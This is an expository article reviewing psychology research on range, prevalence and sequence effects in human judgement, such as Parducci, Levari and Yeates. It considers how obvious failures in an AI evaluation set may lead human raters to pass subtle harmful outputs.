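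One of the ten comparisons came from a game in which people won small sums by turning over cards. For one group, the payouts ranged from 1 to 21 cents, mostly near the top. For the other, they ranged from 7 to 27 cents, mostly near the bottom. Both groups won 14 cents per card on average, but the first group's mean satisfaction was 4.5 on a seven-point scale, while the second's was 3.4. Parducci calculates that replacing half of the first group's 21-cent payouts with 30-cent ones would have lowered its mean rating to 4.0, despite the extra money.

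The same arithmetic could mislead a developer who tracks average harm scores, because a model that has begun to give an occasional lethal answer could look slightly safer than before. In the worked example, the average rating of the original five outputs is 4.0. Adding the output of severity 10 lowers the average to 3.56, because the new output's rating of 7 is only 3 points above the old average, while the ratings of the other five fall by a total of 5.67 points.

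### Wrongdoings and punishments

Judgements of harm are closer to moral judgements than to ratings of squares. In *The Relativism of Absolute Judgments* (1968), Parducci had students rate wrongdoings in either a mostly mild or a mostly severe list. Students given the severe list judged the acts that appeared in both lists less harshly. Testing the hypothesis about evaluation sets requires a similar comparison, with outputs in place of wrongdoings.

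In *Morality Judgments*, Birnbaum (1972) had 81 students rate 16 of these acts on a nine-point scale. With the scores reversed so that lower means worse, keeping a dime found in a telephone booth averaged 8.79, pocketing the tip left for a waitress 4.85, and poisoning a neighbour's barking dog 1.95. The students disagreed much more about the tip than about the dime (the standard deviations were 2.04 and 0.68). A small shift in ratings can also move acts in the middle of the scale across a cutoff more easily than acts at either end. If range-frequency theory is right, these averages also depend on which other acts were on the list.

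People also judge punishments by comparison. Aldrovandi, Wood and Brown (2013), in *Sentencing, severity, and social norms*, varied the other prison sentences people were considering. People judged the same sentence to be about four times stricter when it was the second longest in the set than when it was the fifth longest. In another of their studies, people rated the seriousness of their own illegal software downloading. Where they believed they ranked among other people predicted their ratings, but the amount they downloaded did not. On average, they thought 84% of people downloaded more than they did.

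That belief was usually wrong, so people can apparently judge by comparison with cases they have only imagined. A rater who assumes that chatbots often recommend overdoses might judge a missing warning leniently before seeing any answer that recommends one. However, the downloading study measured a correlation, and it concerned people's own behaviour, which they have reasons to excuse.

Aldrovandi and colleagues explain their results by rank alone, without the range. Rank also matters in Birnbaum and Rouvere's experiments, but the extremes changed the ratings even when every shared salary kept its rank. This difference matters in practice because a single overdose answer in a long job would do almost no harm if only rank mattered.

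Some evidence on moral judgement goes the other way. *Reluctance to Downplay* reports seven experiments with 6,075 American adults. People who judged a lesser wrong first readily condemned a worse one more strongly, but those who judged the worse wrong first distinguished less between the two and often condemned the lesser one just as strongly.

Geiser, Silver and Small (2022) asked people to judge the sexual misconduct of the comedian Louis CK and the film producer Harvey Weinstein. On a scale from 0 to 10, people recommended a punishment of 4.9 for Louis CK when they judged him first and 5.5 when they judged Weinstein first. The share who gave both men the same punishment rose from 6% to 17%. This shift toward the more extreme case is called assimilation, and a rater who behaved this way would flag subtle failures more often after seeing an obvious one.

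*Reluctance to Downplay* suggests that calling one wrong less bad than another can sound like excusing it, which makes the speaker look bad. Consistent with this, the asymmetry was larger for judgements that reflect on the speaker's moral character and for wrongs that seem especially important to condemn. Someone scoring racist or sexually abusive outputs may well have reason to fear that a 2 will look like approval, particularly if colleagues or an employer can see the scores, while a rater who checks drug doses has little reason to. The kind of failure therefore probably affects the direction of the shift, and evaluators should test whether results from one category of harm hold for another before applying them.

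### Why a pass/fail verdict may shift more

In 1986, Parducci and Wedell found that surrounding items changed people's ratings more on a scale with three categories than on one with nine. Many evaluation sets ask raters for a pass/fail verdict instead of a score. If the trend continues down to two categories, surrounding items change these verdicts more than they change ratings on any longer scale.

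This could happen because raters tend to use categories equally often. A rater who split verdicts exactly evenly between flag and pass would flag the worse half of any set. In the worked example with five outputs of severity 10, that rater would flag only those five and pass every milder flaw. Raters of chatbot outputs surely don't expect half of them to fail, but the target need not be an equal split. Birnbaum and Rouvere point out that a teacher may aim to give fewer As than Bs. Similarly, a rater who expects about one output in ten to be a failure, and adjusts the verdicts to fit, could fill that quota with overdose answers alone.

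Context may also change how well raters tell items apart. One version of range-frequency theory for two-category ratings assumes that people compare each item with a typical member of each category, on a scale that the context has already stretched or squeezed. Items that end up closer together on that scale are harder to distinguish. An experiment in which people sorted squares into two size categories was consistent with this account. They distinguished the same squares better when the range of sizes was narrower, and also when more of the squares were close in size to those being compared.

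In the worked example, the ratings of the flaws with severity 2 and 3 differ by 1.50 points in the original set. Adding one output of severity 10 reduces the gap to 0.93, and adding five reduces it to 0.67. If the random variation in the rater's judgement stayed at one point, the d′ between the two flaws would fall by the same amounts. Obvious failures could therefore lower a rater's sensitivity to subtle ones as well as raise the flagging threshold. An analyst who assumed that context affects only the threshold might mistake the drop in d′ for an effect of fatigue.

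### Does the flaw look milder, or only the word?

These results might reflect only a change in how raters use the scale. When people call a mouse large, they mean large for a mouse, and raters who give a missing warning a 2 may likewise mean only that it is mild compared with the rest of the set.

Mellers and Birnbaum (1983), in *Contextual Effects in Social Judgment*, found good evidence for this view. They had 160 undergraduates grade imaginary students' performance on a nine-point scale from "very very bad" to "very very good". Most of the undergraduates saw two exam scores for each student. Every set of two-exam records contained the same 40 pairs of scores, plus 120 records that varied between sets. Most students had low totals in one version and high totals in the other. The shared pairs got better grades in the version with mostly low totals, as range-frequency theory predicts.

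Mellers and Birnbaum could work out where the shift arose because they used two exams. Suppose that a set with many weak students made a score of 20 seem closer to 35 than to 5. A student with 20 on both exams could then overtake one with 5 and 35, which would change the order of the students. If the context affected only the last step, in which the judge turns an overall impression into a grade, the order would stay the same.

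Mellers and Birnbaum estimated the underlying value of each exam score separately for each set, assuming that judges added or averaged the two scores, and got nearly identical estimates. A model that used the same values for every set, with range-frequency theory for the final step of assigning a grade, reproduced the average grades with a correlation of 0.998. The context changed the grades that judges gave, but apparently not how they valued the exam scores. Grades from judges who had also seen a histogram of the exam scores shifted in much the same way as those from the other judges.

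Exam scores may be unusually resistant to the influence of other scores because they are already clear numbers. The value people attach to an item can also change when they have to weigh different kinds of things against each other. Mellers and Birnbaum cite an experiment in which people judged how unfairly universities paid staff of differing merit. The value people attached to a salary depended on the other salaries, and the value they attached to a level of merit depended on the other levels of merit. A rater who weighs the danger of an omission against the usefulness of the rest of the answer may be making this kind of comparison. If so, obvious failures could change which of two answers the rater prefers, as well as the rating each one gets.

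The results with squares are also evidence against the idea that context changes only people's choice of words. If people merely reserved the word "large" for bigger squares, their cutoff would move, but they would still distinguish the squares just as well. The context seems to have affected their judgment before they chose a word, although random variation in how people use the rating scale might produce the same pattern.

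For ratings of text, the most direct test would place the same several probe items in sets with and without obvious failures. If raters ranked the probes differently in the two sets, more than their use of the rating words would have changed. If the ranking stayed the same, raters might only be using the words differently, but all the flaws might also look milder to them. Asking raters how many users in a thousand each answer would harm could help to distinguish these two explanations.

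Even if the sceptic is right, the verdicts are still wrong. A developer who uses 4 as the cutoff will pass a silent answer rated 2.87, whatever the rater privately thinks of it. With a seven-point scale, the developer can at least see that the silent answer scored below the overdose answer and above the sound one, and can lower the cutoff later. If raters give only pass/fail labels, the silent answer and the sound one get the same label, and the developer can't separate them later by changing the cutoff.

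## What happens when failures become more or less common

Adding obvious failures to an evaluation set usually makes failures a larger share of the set, and psychologists have found two opposite reactions to this kind of change. In visual search, people miss a larger proportion of targets when targets are rare, so raters should flag more when failures are common. But people who sort items into categories sometimes widen a category when clear examples of it become rare, and narrow it when clear examples become common. Raters who do this will pass more subtle failures as the share of failures rises.

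### Rare targets are easy to miss

Psychologists call the first pattern the low-prevalence effect, where "prevalence" means the share of items that are targets. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which people looked for guns and knives in simulated X-rays of luggage. Misses rose considerably when the share of bags with a weapon fell from 50% to 2%, mainly because people wanted more evidence before reporting one. Radiologists and airport security staff show the effect too. It also occurs when people judge one signal at a time, so it doesn't depend on searching a crowded image. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that human labellers likewise had fewer misses and more false alarms as the share of positive items rose.

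This is roughly how a rater who wants to make few mistakes should behave. If d′ is 2.5 and the failure share falls from 50% to 10%, the best threshold rises by about 0.9 standard deviations.

People may also give up sooner in search tasks when they rarely find anything. Checking a long medical answer for omissions is a kind of search, so rare failures could lead raters to skim as well as raise their threshold for marking a failure.

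### Dots, faces and research proposals

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues found the opposite pattern in seven studies with Harvard students. In each study, the share of targets changed for some participants and stayed the same for others. Nobody was told after a judgement whether it was right.

| Study | Task | People analysed | What happened to the share of targets |
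| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Is this dot blue? (1,000 dots) | 21 | Fell from 50% to 6% |
| 2 | The same | 39 | Fell, after a warning that it would |
| 3 | The same (800 dots) | 91 | Fell, with requests and payment for consistency in some groups |
| 4 | The same (800 dots) | 37 | Fell gradually or suddenly |
| 5 | The same (1,000 dots) | 22 | Rose from 6% to 50% |
| 6 | Is this person a threat? (800 faces) | 48 | Fell from 50% to 6% |
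| 7 | Should this research go ahead? (240 proposals) | 84 | Fell from 33% to 4% |

In Study 1, people judged whether dots were blue. Each dot appeared for half a second, in one of 100 shades between very purple and very blue. For one group, the share of dots from the blue half of the range was 50% for the first 200 dots, then dropped in steps to 40%, 28% and 16%, and stayed at 6% from the 351st dot on. By the last 200 dots, people in this group were calling some shades blue that they had earlier called not blue. In the group with a constant share, the answers for each shade hardly changed. The groups were small, but each person made 1,000 judgements, and the difference between the groups was far larger than chance would explain (z = 7.14).

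The shift occurred even when Levari and colleagues told people in Study 2 that blue dots would become less common. In Study 4, it was about as large when the share of blue dots fell suddenly from 50% to 6% as when it fell gradually.

Study 3 added two groups that also saw a falling share of blue dots. One was asked to judge a dot the same way if it came up again. The other was also told that the five most consistent participants would each win $10. Both groups still shifted. In the statistical model, the difference from the constant group was 22.0 with no request, 27.8 with the request alone, and 15.3 with the request and the prize. The prize may therefore have weakened the shift, but these numbers are only a rough guide to its size because they measure how much the change over time depended on a dot's colour. A threshold that moved by the same distance for every colour would barely affect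 them. The plotted answers show the shift more clearly, with more "blue" responses to the middle shades in all three groups.

A $10 prize for a few people is a weak incentive, and it is hard to judge 100 similar shades consistently without a record of earlier answers. So the failure of the request to be consistent doesn't show that a written standard with examples would fail too.

Study 5 comes closest to an evaluation set that gains failures. Of the first 200 dots, 6% were from the blue half, and the share then rose to 50%. People became less likely to call the middle shades blue (model coefficient −8.1, 95% confidence interval −12.3 to −4.1). If blue dots stand for failures, the raters began to pass borderline failures as failures became common. However, this was one experiment with 22 people, and Levari and colleagues did not test a rising share with faces or research proposals.

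Study 7 used the material most like an evaluation set, because people read short texts and judged whether something was acceptable. Levari and colleagues wrote 381 descriptions of experiments on human volunteers. They recruited 361 people online to rate subsets of them on whether the experiment should be allowed, from 1 ("definitely not") to 7 ("definitely"). They classed proposals with an average rating above 6 as ethical, those above 4 and up to 6 as ambiguous, and the rest as unethical, and kept the 273 on which raters agreed most. In one ethical proposal, participants list cities they would like to visit. In an ambiguous one, they receive a plant that causes itching but is presented as a remedy for it. In an unethical one, they lick frozen human faeces.

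The 84 students then played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 proposals. For half of the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. By the end, these students rejected ambiguous proposals more often than at the start, while the other students' rejection rate did not change (z = 4.98). So the shift also occurs when people can read at their own pace and the judgement is moral. If the shift also works in reverse, people who began to see many outrageous proposals would become more likely to approve the proposal about the itching plant.

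Levari and colleagues regard widening a category when clear examples become rare as a mistake only in some settings. A shopper can sensibly start to count speckled bananas as ripe when the yellow ones run out, but a police officer shouldn't start to count jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls. Rating AI outputs against a fixed standard is more like the police officer's job, since a missing warning is just as dangerous when another answer recommends an overdose.

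Later attempts to repeat the finding have mostly succeeded. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020) ran the dot and ethics tasks with 60 younger and 60 older people and found a weaker shift in the older group. Clearer Thinking, which repeats published psychology experiments, did not find the effect when 201 women judged whether pictures of bodies were overweight, although an earlier study with 419 women had. Clearer Thinking attributes the failure mostly to showing very few bodies in the range where judgements were likely to shift, so the result is weak evidence against the effect.

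### Answer feedback reverses the shift

Lyu and colleagues, who included Levari, suspected that answer feedback explained the conflict. They recruited 60 people online to do the blue-or-not task twice, once with feedback after every dot and once without, and analysed data from 51 of them. In each run, 50% of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the colour range. That share then dropped without notice to 10% for the remaining 400 dots.

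After blue dots became rarer, people without feedback were more likely to call a given dot blue, as in Levari's studies, but people with feedback were less likely to, as in visual search. Their ability to tell the colors apart stayed largely the same in both runs, so the change was mainly in their threshold for calling a dot blue.

A second experiment replaced the dots with shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, and 48 people judged whether each was a "Bouba", a made-up name for the rounded kind. Feedback again raised the threshold when Boubas became rare. Without feedback, the threshold fell, but only for people who did that condition first. d′ also dropped slightly in some comparisons, for example from 2.59 to 2.33.

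Feedback taught people where the experimenters had drawn the line between blue and not blue, yet people still moved away from that line when blue dots became rare. They even rejected some of the bluest dots, which is hard to explain by a small change in threshold. Because they also answered faster, Lyu and colleagues suggest that some of these errors came from haste.

### Watching one's answers or one's errors

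Lyu and colleagues attribute the reversal to what people can keep track of. Without feedback, people know only how often they have given each answer. When blue dots become rare, they notice that they seldom answer "blue", suspect that they have become too reluctant to do so, and compensate by answering "blue" more often. With feedback, they also know which answers were wrong. When few dots are blue, most errors are false alarms, so people answer "blue" less often to avoid them.

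The same reasoning gives a prediction for evaluation sets. Take the medicine rater from the earlier example, who flags 60% of subtle failures and 11% of sound outputs, and suppose that this rater flags every obvious failure. Before any shift in the threshold, the counts would be:

| Set | Outputs flagged | False alarms | Misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 sound outputs, 10 subtle failures | 16 of 100 | 10 | 4 |
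| 80 subtle failures added | 64 of 180 | 10 | 36 |
| 80 obvious failures added instead | 96 of 180 | 10 | 4 |

Both additions raise the failure share from 10% to 50%. If the new failures are subtle, a rater with feedback will hear mostly about misses and should lower the threshold for flagging an output. If they are obvious, the rater makes the same errors as before, so the feedback gives no reason to lower it. But a rater without feedback now flags 53% of outputs instead of 16%, and may well conclude that this is too many. Lyu and colleagues' account therefore implies that feedback protects much less against added obvious failures than their experiments might suggest. Those experiments changed the share of the entire blue half, including the shades that people often got wrong.

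Judging an answer correctly may also shift a rater's threshold. Mill and colleagues gave ferrets feedback on every trial and found that their thresholds were higher after a hit than after a miss. If raters react the same way, a run of easily flagged overdose answers would raise their thresholds even when they get feedback.

Lyu and colleagues also found that people who began with feedback kept their high threshold in the later run without it, even though half of the items were targets again. In the shape experiment, this carryover removed the widening altogether.

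*How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) studied this carry-over on a much larger scale. In an online labelling contest, 803 people judged whether pictures of skin showed melanoma or a harmless mole, in blocks of 80. Melanomas made up 20% or 50% of each block, and people did the blocks with or without feedback. After a 20% block with feedback, people had a higher threshold for calling a picture melanoma in the next block, whatever kind it was, and after a 50% block with feedback they had a lower one. The effect was as strong in the second half of the next block as in the first, and Wolfe found no sign that it faded when people took a break of hours or days. Blocks without feedback had no reliable effect on the next block.

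### Why the threshold shifts without feedback

Watching one's own answers is one possible reason for the widening that Levari found. In *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change* (2022), Levari explains it with Parducci's theory. When blue dots become rare, a middling dot is bluer than most of the others, so its rank goes up. If range and rank have equal weight and people call a dot blue when it scores above one half, reducing the blue share from 50% to 6% moves the boundary from the middle of the colour range to about 35% of the way from the purple end.

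If this explanation is right, it should be possible to cancel the shift by changing the range. Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* reports that when Levari extended the range of the rarer category while making its members rarer, the shift shrank or disappeared. The more extreme targets made people less willing to count ambiguous items as targets. This is the most direct evidence in this line of research that the blatant end of a range matters in its own right. In an evaluation set that gains obvious failures, range and rank would both make a subtle failure look milder, so they would not cancel out.

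Robert Wilson, a psychologist, explains the same data by the influence of recent items and answers. Devine and colleagues set out the model, which is equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β_f f + β_F F + β_C C))

Here p is the probability of flagging the current item (or calling it blue), and f is how strongly the item resembles a target. F and C are weighted sums of past items and past answers, with the most recent counting most. The constant β₀ is the person's general readiness to flag, and the other β values are weights. Past items shift the judgement in the opposite direction, so a very blue dot makes the next one look less blue. Past answers make the person more likely to give the same answer again. The threshold shifts if the effect of past items is stronger than the effect of past answers. Devine and colleagues found that older people repeated their answers more, which may partly explain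 why their thresholds shifted less.

Wilson's equation has no term for the share of targets. The same pushes and pulls operate when the share is constant, and they produce a shift only because changing the share changes the recent items. Obvious failures should have an especially strong effect in this model. The pull from the rater's past responses is the same whether the rater flagged an overdose answer or a silent one, but the overdose answer is a much more extreme item, so it adds more to the push.

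Criterion-setting theory (Treisman and Williams, 1984) attributes similar effects to shifts in the threshold. One process moves the threshold towards the average evidence of recent items, which keeps it where it can separate them. Another makes people slightly more likely to repeat their last answer, on the assumption that the world rarely changes from one moment to the next.

The effect depends heavily on how severe the added failures are. In the earlier example, the evidence averages 0 for the 50 sound outputs and 1 for the 50 silent answers, so the overall average is 0.5. Adding 100 more silent answers raises it to 0.75, but adding 100 overdose answers, whose evidence averages 4, raises it to 2.25. If the threshold moved all the way to the average, the rater would pass 40% of the silent answers in the first case and 89% in the second. Real shifts would be smaller because the tendency to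 repeat answers counteracts them.

Existing experiments barely distinguish between these explanations. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two successful replications with colours, and both range-frequency theory and criterion-setting theory could predict the size of the shift and how it developed over time. Levari's 2022 result fits the other accounts too, since a few very blue dots can shift later judgements as much as a larger number of moderately blue ones.

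The same replications included a task in which people judged how similar colours were without naming them. Perceived similarity also changed when 90% of the colours came from one category. Since nobody had to answer "blue" in this task, people can't have been correcting how often they did so. At least some of the surrounding items' influence therefore seems to be on perception, although Mellers and Birnbaum found no such change in how people valued exam scores.

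An experimenter could separate the explanations by changing only the number of blatant items and keeping the sound and subtle ones the same. Most of the dot experiments could not do this because the blue half ran from barely blue to vividly blue, and all those shades became more or less common together. Study 7 came closer, since it had separate categories for ambiguous and unethical proposals, but it only made the unethical ones rarer.

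All these explanations predict that adding obvious failures will make raters without feedback pass more subtle ones, but they differ on what affects the size of the shift. If raters monitor their own answers, the number of obvious failures should matter, but an overdose of 8,000 mg should have no more effect than one of 4,000 mg when the rater flags both. In range-frequency theory, a single extreme failure can widen the range against which raters judge the whole set. In Wilson's model and criterion-setting theory, the effect should be strongest soon after an obvious failure and then fade.

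### Which way raters of AI outputs should move

Many raters who judge harm are in a similar position to Levari's ethics reviewers. If they get no feedback on their answers, don't know what share of the outputs are failures and have no precise standard, adding obvious failures should raise their threshold for flagging an output. This is most likely when they notice a change, for example when they move from a model with few harmful outputs to one with many obviously harmful ones. Raters who see the same mix from the start have no earlier flagging rate to compare with, although the range of outputs and each output's rank within the set could still affect their ratings.

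The shift may be small. In Wolfe's melanoma task, the average threshold without feedback was almost the same at a 20% share (c = 0.31) as at 50% (c = 0.34). In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked novices and medical professionals to identify abnormal blood cells, and found no significant shift in either group without feedback. They conclude from earlier work that the widening is robust for judgements without a clear standard, such as whether a colour is blue, but inconsistent for tasks such as deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Raters who check a dose against a reference table should therefore shift less than raters who decide whether an answer is irresponsible.

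Knowing the failure share can also reverse the direction of the shift. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe cite an experiment in which people learned the share of targets before each block, got no feedback on their answers, and raised their threshold when targets were rare. Levari's warning in Study 2 did not have this effect, perhaps because people were told only that blue dots would become less common, without a figure. Raters who are told that half of the outputs are failures will probably flag more readily than raters who have to guess the share.

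For raters who get feedback on their answers, whether their threshold for flagging an output rises or falls should depend on what the obvious failures replace, as it does for the best threshold. If they replace sound outputs, misses make up more of the errors, so the threshold should fall. If they replace subtle failures, it should rise. If they are added without replacing anything, feedback should change the threshold little.

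Given Wolfe's results, an earlier training session with feedback could matter as much as the current set. Raters who trained on a set with many failures, including subtle ones they missed, should start their real work with a lower threshold for flagging failures. If the failures in training were all obvious, raters would have missed almost none, and most of the feedback on their errors would have been about false alarms. They could then start work less willing to flag a missing warning than if they had trained on subtle failures.

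## How one item affects the rating of the next

Suppose two raters judge the same outputs in different orders. One reads the silent answer right after an overdose answer, and the other reads it after a sound one. They may rate the silent answer differently, even though both see the same range of severity and the same share of failures.

In Wilson's model, an overdose answer makes the next output look milder, but judging it makes the rater more likely to give the same verdict again. Numerical judgements show a similar drift towards the previous response, as Matthews and Stewart (2009) found in *Psychophysics and the judgment of price* when they asked people to judge the prices of a series of items. Raters can also anchor on a number, so one who has just written a 5 may find a 4 more natural than a 2, whatever the next output contains.

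These influences can occur together. Across experiments in which 1,613 people estimated quantities, their estimates moved away from the quantity they had just seen and towards the number they had just given, and the two effects added up.

### Towards the last item, away from earlier ones

Both directions appear in experiments where people identify tones by number. A typical experiment uses ten tones that differ only in pitch or loudness, and people are told the right number after each answer. They do surprisingly badly, even when they can easily tell neighbouring tones apart. Their answers drift towards the tone they heard just before and, more weakly, away from earlier tones.

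Stewart, Brown and Chater, in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, explain this with their relative judgement model. They assume that people don't rely on a lasting memory of what a 6 sounds like. People hear how far the new tone is from the last one and add that difference to the last correct number:

R = F + D/λ + noise

Here R is the response before the person settles on a whole number, F is the correct number for the previous tone, and D is the perceived difference between the two tones. The constant λ is the difference that the person treats as one point. It equals 1 if they judge the spacing of the tones correctly.

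The perceived difference also contains traces of earlier differences:

D = (S₀ − S₁) + α₁(S₁ − S₂) + α₂(S₂ − S₃) + …

S₀ is the true position of the current item, S₁ is that of the item before it, and so on. The weights α lie between 0 and 1 and are smaller for earlier items.

Suppose a rater sees several mild items, then a severe one, then another mild one. The rater should perceive a large drop in severity at the last item, but a trace of the earlier rise cancels part of it, so the item seems more severe than it is. If one more mild item follows, the remaining trace is from the drop, so this item seems milder than it is.

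The next table applies the model to harm scores from 1 to 10. The weights (0.223, 0.174, 0.125, 0.088 and 0.058, with λ at 0.885) come from Stewart and colleagues' fit to an earlier identification experiment, so the sizes of the effects are only illustrative. The current output deserves a 3, as do all earlier outputs except those listed.

| Earlier outputs that deserve a 10 | Model's score for the current output |
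| --- | --- |
| None | 3.0 |
| Only the last one | 3.9 |
| Only the one before last | 2.6 |
| The second to sixth back, but not the last | 1.2 |
| All of the last six | 2.1 |

A single obvious failure therefore raises the score of the next output and slightly lowers the one after that. A long run of obvious failures lowers the next score because λ is below 1, which makes the rater overestimate the drop from a 10 to a 3. If λ were 1, a long run would have no effect.

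The model requires the correct number for the previous item, which most raters of AI outputs never learn. Stewart and colleagues assume that people who get no answer feedback use their own last answer instead. In a simulation of 100,000 trials, this assumption removed the contrast with earlier items, and responses drifted towards those items as well, as they do in experiments without feedback. If this is right, an obvious failure should make raters without feedback score the following outputs as more harmful.

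A previous number can bias the next answer towards it even when there is nothing to perceive. Stewart and colleagues describe an experiment by Ward and Lockhead in which people guessed numbers without seeing or hearing any item. Their guesses drifted towards the last number the experimenters had announced as correct.

### The same tones, sorted into two categories

The direction reverses when people sort tones into two groups instead of numbering them. In *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*, Stewart, Brown and Chater played tones between 600 and 656 Hz to ten students, who learned from feedback on their answers to put the five lowest in one category and the five highest in the other. Tone 5 was the low tone closest to the boundary. Students misclassified it more often after tone 1, the most extreme member of its own category, than after tone 10, the most extreme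 member of the other.

If the low category stands for failures, tone 1 corresponds to the overdose answer and tone 5 to the silent answer. A rater who behaved like these students would pass the silent answer more often right after an overdose answer, as the hypothesis predicts.

One strategy that would produce this error is to repeat the last category after a small change and switch after a large one. Stewart and colleagues calculate that it can reach 85% accuracy with no memory of where the boundary lies. It fails after a large jump within one category. By their formula, someone who used only this strategy would classify tone 5 correctly only about 4% of the time after tone 1. The students did much better, perhaps because they also used earlier tones or had some memory of the boundary.

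In a second experiment, with shapes instead of tones, the effect was about half as large. People can judge the size of a shape against the edges of the screen, which may have made them depend less on the previous shape.

Stewart later found both effects in the same people, who numbered tones in some blocks and sorted them in others. Stewart and colleagues had no explanation for the reversal, but it means the response format can affect the direction of the shift, so a result from ten-point harm scores may not hold for pass/fail verdicts.

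### Physicians judging borderline trainees

In the experiment closest to the hypothesis, conducted online in 2011, 41 experienced physicians from England and Wales watched videos of first-year doctors interviewing patients. They scored the doctors as they would in the Mini-CEX, a standard assessment of trainees at work. The researchers randomly assigned 20 physicians to begin with three good performances and 21 to begin with three poor ones. Everyone then scored the same three borderline performances on a six-point scale, where 1 meant well below expectations, 3 borderline and 6 well above expectations.

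| Verdict on the borderline performances | After good performances | After poor performances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fail | 33 of 60 (55%) | 15 of 63 (24%) |
| In between | 22 of 60 (37%) | 23 of 63 (37%) |
| Pass | 5 of 60 (8%) | 25 of 63 (40%) |

Professional assessors gave an average score of 2.7 after watching good performances and 3.4 after watching poor ones, a difference of 0.67 points (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 1.07). In signal detection terms, the threshold for failing a trainee was about 0.8 standard deviations higher in the group that had watched poor performances, or 1.1 higher if the in-between verdicts also count as flags, which is a large shift after only three videos.

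However, nobody scored the borderline performances without seeing others first, so the good performances may have lowered the scores, the poor ones may have raised them, or both. The result applies most directly to an evaluation set in which obvious failures replace sound outputs, and less directly to one in which they replace subtle failures. The study also had no outside standard to show which group had judged the borderline trainees correctly.

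In *Relatively speaking*, Yeates, Cardell and colleagues (2015) added the missing baseline, a score for each performance that an earlier video could not have affected. They randomly divided 61 clinicians into three groups, who watched the same good, borderline and poor performances in different orders, so that each performance came first for one group.

Raters gave the good performance an average of 4.36 when they saw it first and 5.01 when they saw it after the poor one. They gave the borderline performance an average of 3.55 when they saw it first and 2.96 after the good one. A single preceding video produced these large differences (1.3 and 0.7 standard deviations). Ratings of the poor performance did not change significantly when it followed the borderline one.

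No group watched the borderline performance immediately after the poor one, which would have been the best test of the hypothesis. But the higher score for the good performance shows that one bad performance can make the next one look better. If the same happens with AI outputs, an overdose answer will make both subtly flawed and good outputs look better, so raters will catch fewer subtle failures and also wrongly flag fewer good outputs.

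The scores across the series suggested that clinicians were comparing each performance with an average of the recent ones. That would explain why one video could shift their scores, and it implies that a good performance shown after a poor one should weaken the poor one's effect on later ratings.

*'You're certainly relatively competent'* (Yeates, O'Neill and colleagues, 2013) extended the original experiment to a wider range of performances. A later review of that work by Yeates's group concludes that contrast affects more than borderline cases and that assessors are probably unaware of it.

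### What assessors wrote

The clinicians in the 2015 experiment also wrote up to 200 words of feedback on each performance, and the tone of their comments shifted in the same direction as their scores. Yeates and colleagues take this as evidence that the shift in scores was not only due to difficulty in turning an impression into a number. They found no change in the content of the comments, but they only compared how many were about communication with how many were about factual knowledge.

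In *Comparatively salient*, Gingerich, Schokking and Yeates asked 45 people, mostly health professionals and students, to sort the assessors' comments into piles with similar content. The sorters did not know which comments came from assessors who had already watched another performance. Most assessors who watched the borderline performance first described the trainee's questioning as reasonably thorough and relevant. Among those who had already watched the good performance, which included a detailed patient history, only one did so, and more criticised disorganised questions. More assessors wrote wholly complimentary comments about the good trainee's communication if they had already watched the poor performance, in which the trainee communicated badly.

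Assessors seem to have noticed whatever differed most from the previous performance. This would be another way for obvious failures to reduce sensitivity to subtle ones, separate from the stretching of the rating scale. After an answer that recommends an overdose, a rater may notice that the next answer gives the correct dose and pay less attention to its missing warning about bleeding. The omission should be easier to notice after a sound answer that includes the warning. But the assessors' comments are only indirect evidence of attention, since the instructions asked for useful feedback, not a full account of what they had noticed.

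### Smaller effects in real examinations

Yeates, Moreau and Eva looked for contrast in two real assessments, one for new doctors in the United Kingdom and one for applicants to the University of Alberta. They found it in both, but it explained only 5 to 11% of the variation in scores, compared with 24% in the original laboratory experiment. The average score of the three previous candidates predicted a candidate's score better than the last candidate's score alone.

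A more controlled test found no contrast effect. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, used a clinical exam taken by 113 medical students. Some examiners scored videos of students between live candidates. Different examiners saw the same video after stronger or weaker candidates, but this made no difference to its score.

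These examiners had more guidance than the physicians in the earlier experiments. They knew the correct diagnosis, had prompts written for the specific task, and had practised on other recorded performances months before. Yeates and colleagues suggest that detailed task instructions may have reduced the effect, and that examiners may have been too busy to make comparisons.

Another possible reason is that few of the previous candidates performed extremely well or badly. A video counted as following weak candidates if their average score was even slightly below the video's usual score. The exam therefore gives little information about ratings made after a blatant failure.

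Position in the session affected ratings. Videos shown early averaged 19.9 and those shown late averaged 18.6, on a scale from 6 to 27. An experimenter who always showed the obvious failures before the subtle ones could mistake this kind of drift for an effect of the obvious failures.

### A robbery after graver or milder crimes

In *Contrast effect on the perception of the severity of a criminal offence*, Rodríguez and Blanco (2016) found a contrast effect in judgements of harm. They gave 152 students at the University of the Basque Country short descriptions of five crimes, one at a time. For each crime, the students saw the range of prison sentences in the Spanish penal code and chose one of seven evenly spaced sentences within it.

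Half of the students first judged four serious offences, including negligent homicide and the corruption of minors, with sentencing ranges of up to 60 months. The other half first judged four milder offences, including threatening behaviour and a road safety offence, with ranges of up to 24 months. All of the students then judged the same violent robbery, with a range of 12 to 36 months.

Students who had judged the grave offences were more likely to choose 12 or 16 months for the robbery and less likely to choose 32 or 36. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the three sentences in between. The overall association was moderate (χ² = 20.31, 6 degrees of freedom; Cramér's V = 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1). The paper reports p < 0.001, but the p value for these figures is about 0.002, which is still strong evidence of a difference.

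Contrast and anchoring would have opposite effects in this design. Students in the first group had just been choosing larger numbers, so anchoring should have led them to give longer sentences for the robbery, but they gave shorter ones. The crimes were also quite varied, which suggests that an obvious failure can affect how raters judge a subtle one even when the two are of different kinds.

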